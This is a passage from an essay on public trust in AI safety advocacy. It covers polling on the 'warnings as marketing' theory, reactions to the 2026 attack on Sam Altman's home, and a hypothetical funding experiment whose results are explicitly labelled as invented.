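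Public attitudes also fit poorly with the theory that warnings about AI risk are marketing. If the warnings worked as advertising, people who believed them should think better of AI and its makers. In data from Bullock and colleagues, people who perceived more risk trusted AI companies less (a correlation of −0.39) and AI systems less (−0.43). The warnings could still impress investors and recruits, who are a much smaller audience. A warning can also be true even if it helps the company that issues it.

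None of this evidence shows how many people suspect that AI warnings are marketing, or whether the number is growing. Pollsters could easily ask respondents whether company leaders warn about AI because they are worried or because the warnings make their products sound powerful. Until someone does, it is also only plausible that this suspicion reduces trust.

### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

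Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson over the Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home early on 10 April 2026. They also accused him of then trying to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). Because he had written about extinction from AI, the attack risked linking the whole AI safety movement to his alleged crime.

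Campaign groups quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Aguirre called it "a despicable and utterly indefensible act" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. PauseAI had a harder task, because some online commentators had described the suspect as one of its activists. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and then describes his connection to the group. He had joined its chat server, which was open to anyone, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages there.

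The argument about language continued after the condemnations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. It also quoted Mauro Lubrano, a researcher of anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, who thought people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

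Company leaders have issued some of the starkest warnings. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* responded to his plea for a calmer debate by asking who had made it so heated. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, which lets readers allow for possible bias.

Not all the violence over AI in those weeks came from fear of extinction. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that four days earlier, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over a shooting at Altman's home. Axios found no clear trend of AI-related violence. Any damage to reputations could therefore affect the AI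 populists as easily as the safety movement, or fade if no further attacks follow.

Public reaction was less uniform than the official statements. Transformer found Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about the attack or asked how to contribute to bail. Such commenters are a tiny, unrepresentative group, but their approval suggests that some people welcomed the attack as a blow against a billionaire, even though safety campaigners saw it as a catastrophe for their cause.

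No pollster appears to have asked whether the attack changed people's trust in AI safety groups. The nearest evidence comes from Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, which happened to fall before and after the attack. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI did not fall in either party. This question would probably have picked up a large backlash against regulation, but not a smaller loss of respect for campaigners, because a person can want strict rules and still think the people demanding them are dangerous.

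Transformer compares the movement with climate campaigning, in which decades of warnings about disaster have produced less violence against oil executives than one might expect. It suggests that organised politics gives frightened people a better option than violence. That is an argument for groups like PauseAI to keep recruiting in public, although doing so means they will keep meeting people whose behaviour they can't control.

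### An experiment on who pays

Funding is the easiest of these possible causes of distrust to test. A pollster would show everyone the same message from a fictional group, asking Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful AI models before release. The pollster would vary only a sentence about the group's funding and randomly assign people to each version. The results below are invented.

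| Funder named in the message | Trust the group | Think the danger is real | Support the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| A supermarket chain | 44% | 61% | 71% |
| An AI company that would have to pass the tests | 36% | 58% | 70% |
| The same AI company, with a note that the tests would cost it money | 41% | 60% | 70% |

The table includes a supermarket chain because people may distrust any group with a corporate sponsor. Comparing the AI company only with no funder would suggest that its money lowers trust in the group by 14 points. Six of those points come from having a corporate sponsor, and the other eight come from the AI company's stake in the outcome. The last row tests Anthropic's defence that it is inviting more scrutiny of itself. In this example, the defence recovers five of the eight points.

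Comparing the columns here shows that the money reduces trust in the group considerably but barely changes support for the tests. If support for the tests had also fallen by ten points, Anthropic's gifts would be working against the rules they were meant to promote.

To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference, the pollster would need about 1,600 people for each version. With the same numbers, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in how the parties react only if it reached about ten points. The experiment would also need a version that names Anthropic, since Republicans who have heard Trump attack the company might react to the name more than to the conflict of interest. And it should include a message against the tests, paid for by investors in AI companies, because if people discount both sides' messages equally,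 the funding may do little to change which side persuades more people.

Such an experiment would probably measure a larger loss of trust than occurs in ordinary life, because every participant would read the funding sentence. Many people never learn who paid for a message, particularly when a creator doesn't disclose a sponsor. An opponent with an advertising budget could close that gap by repeating the funder's name.
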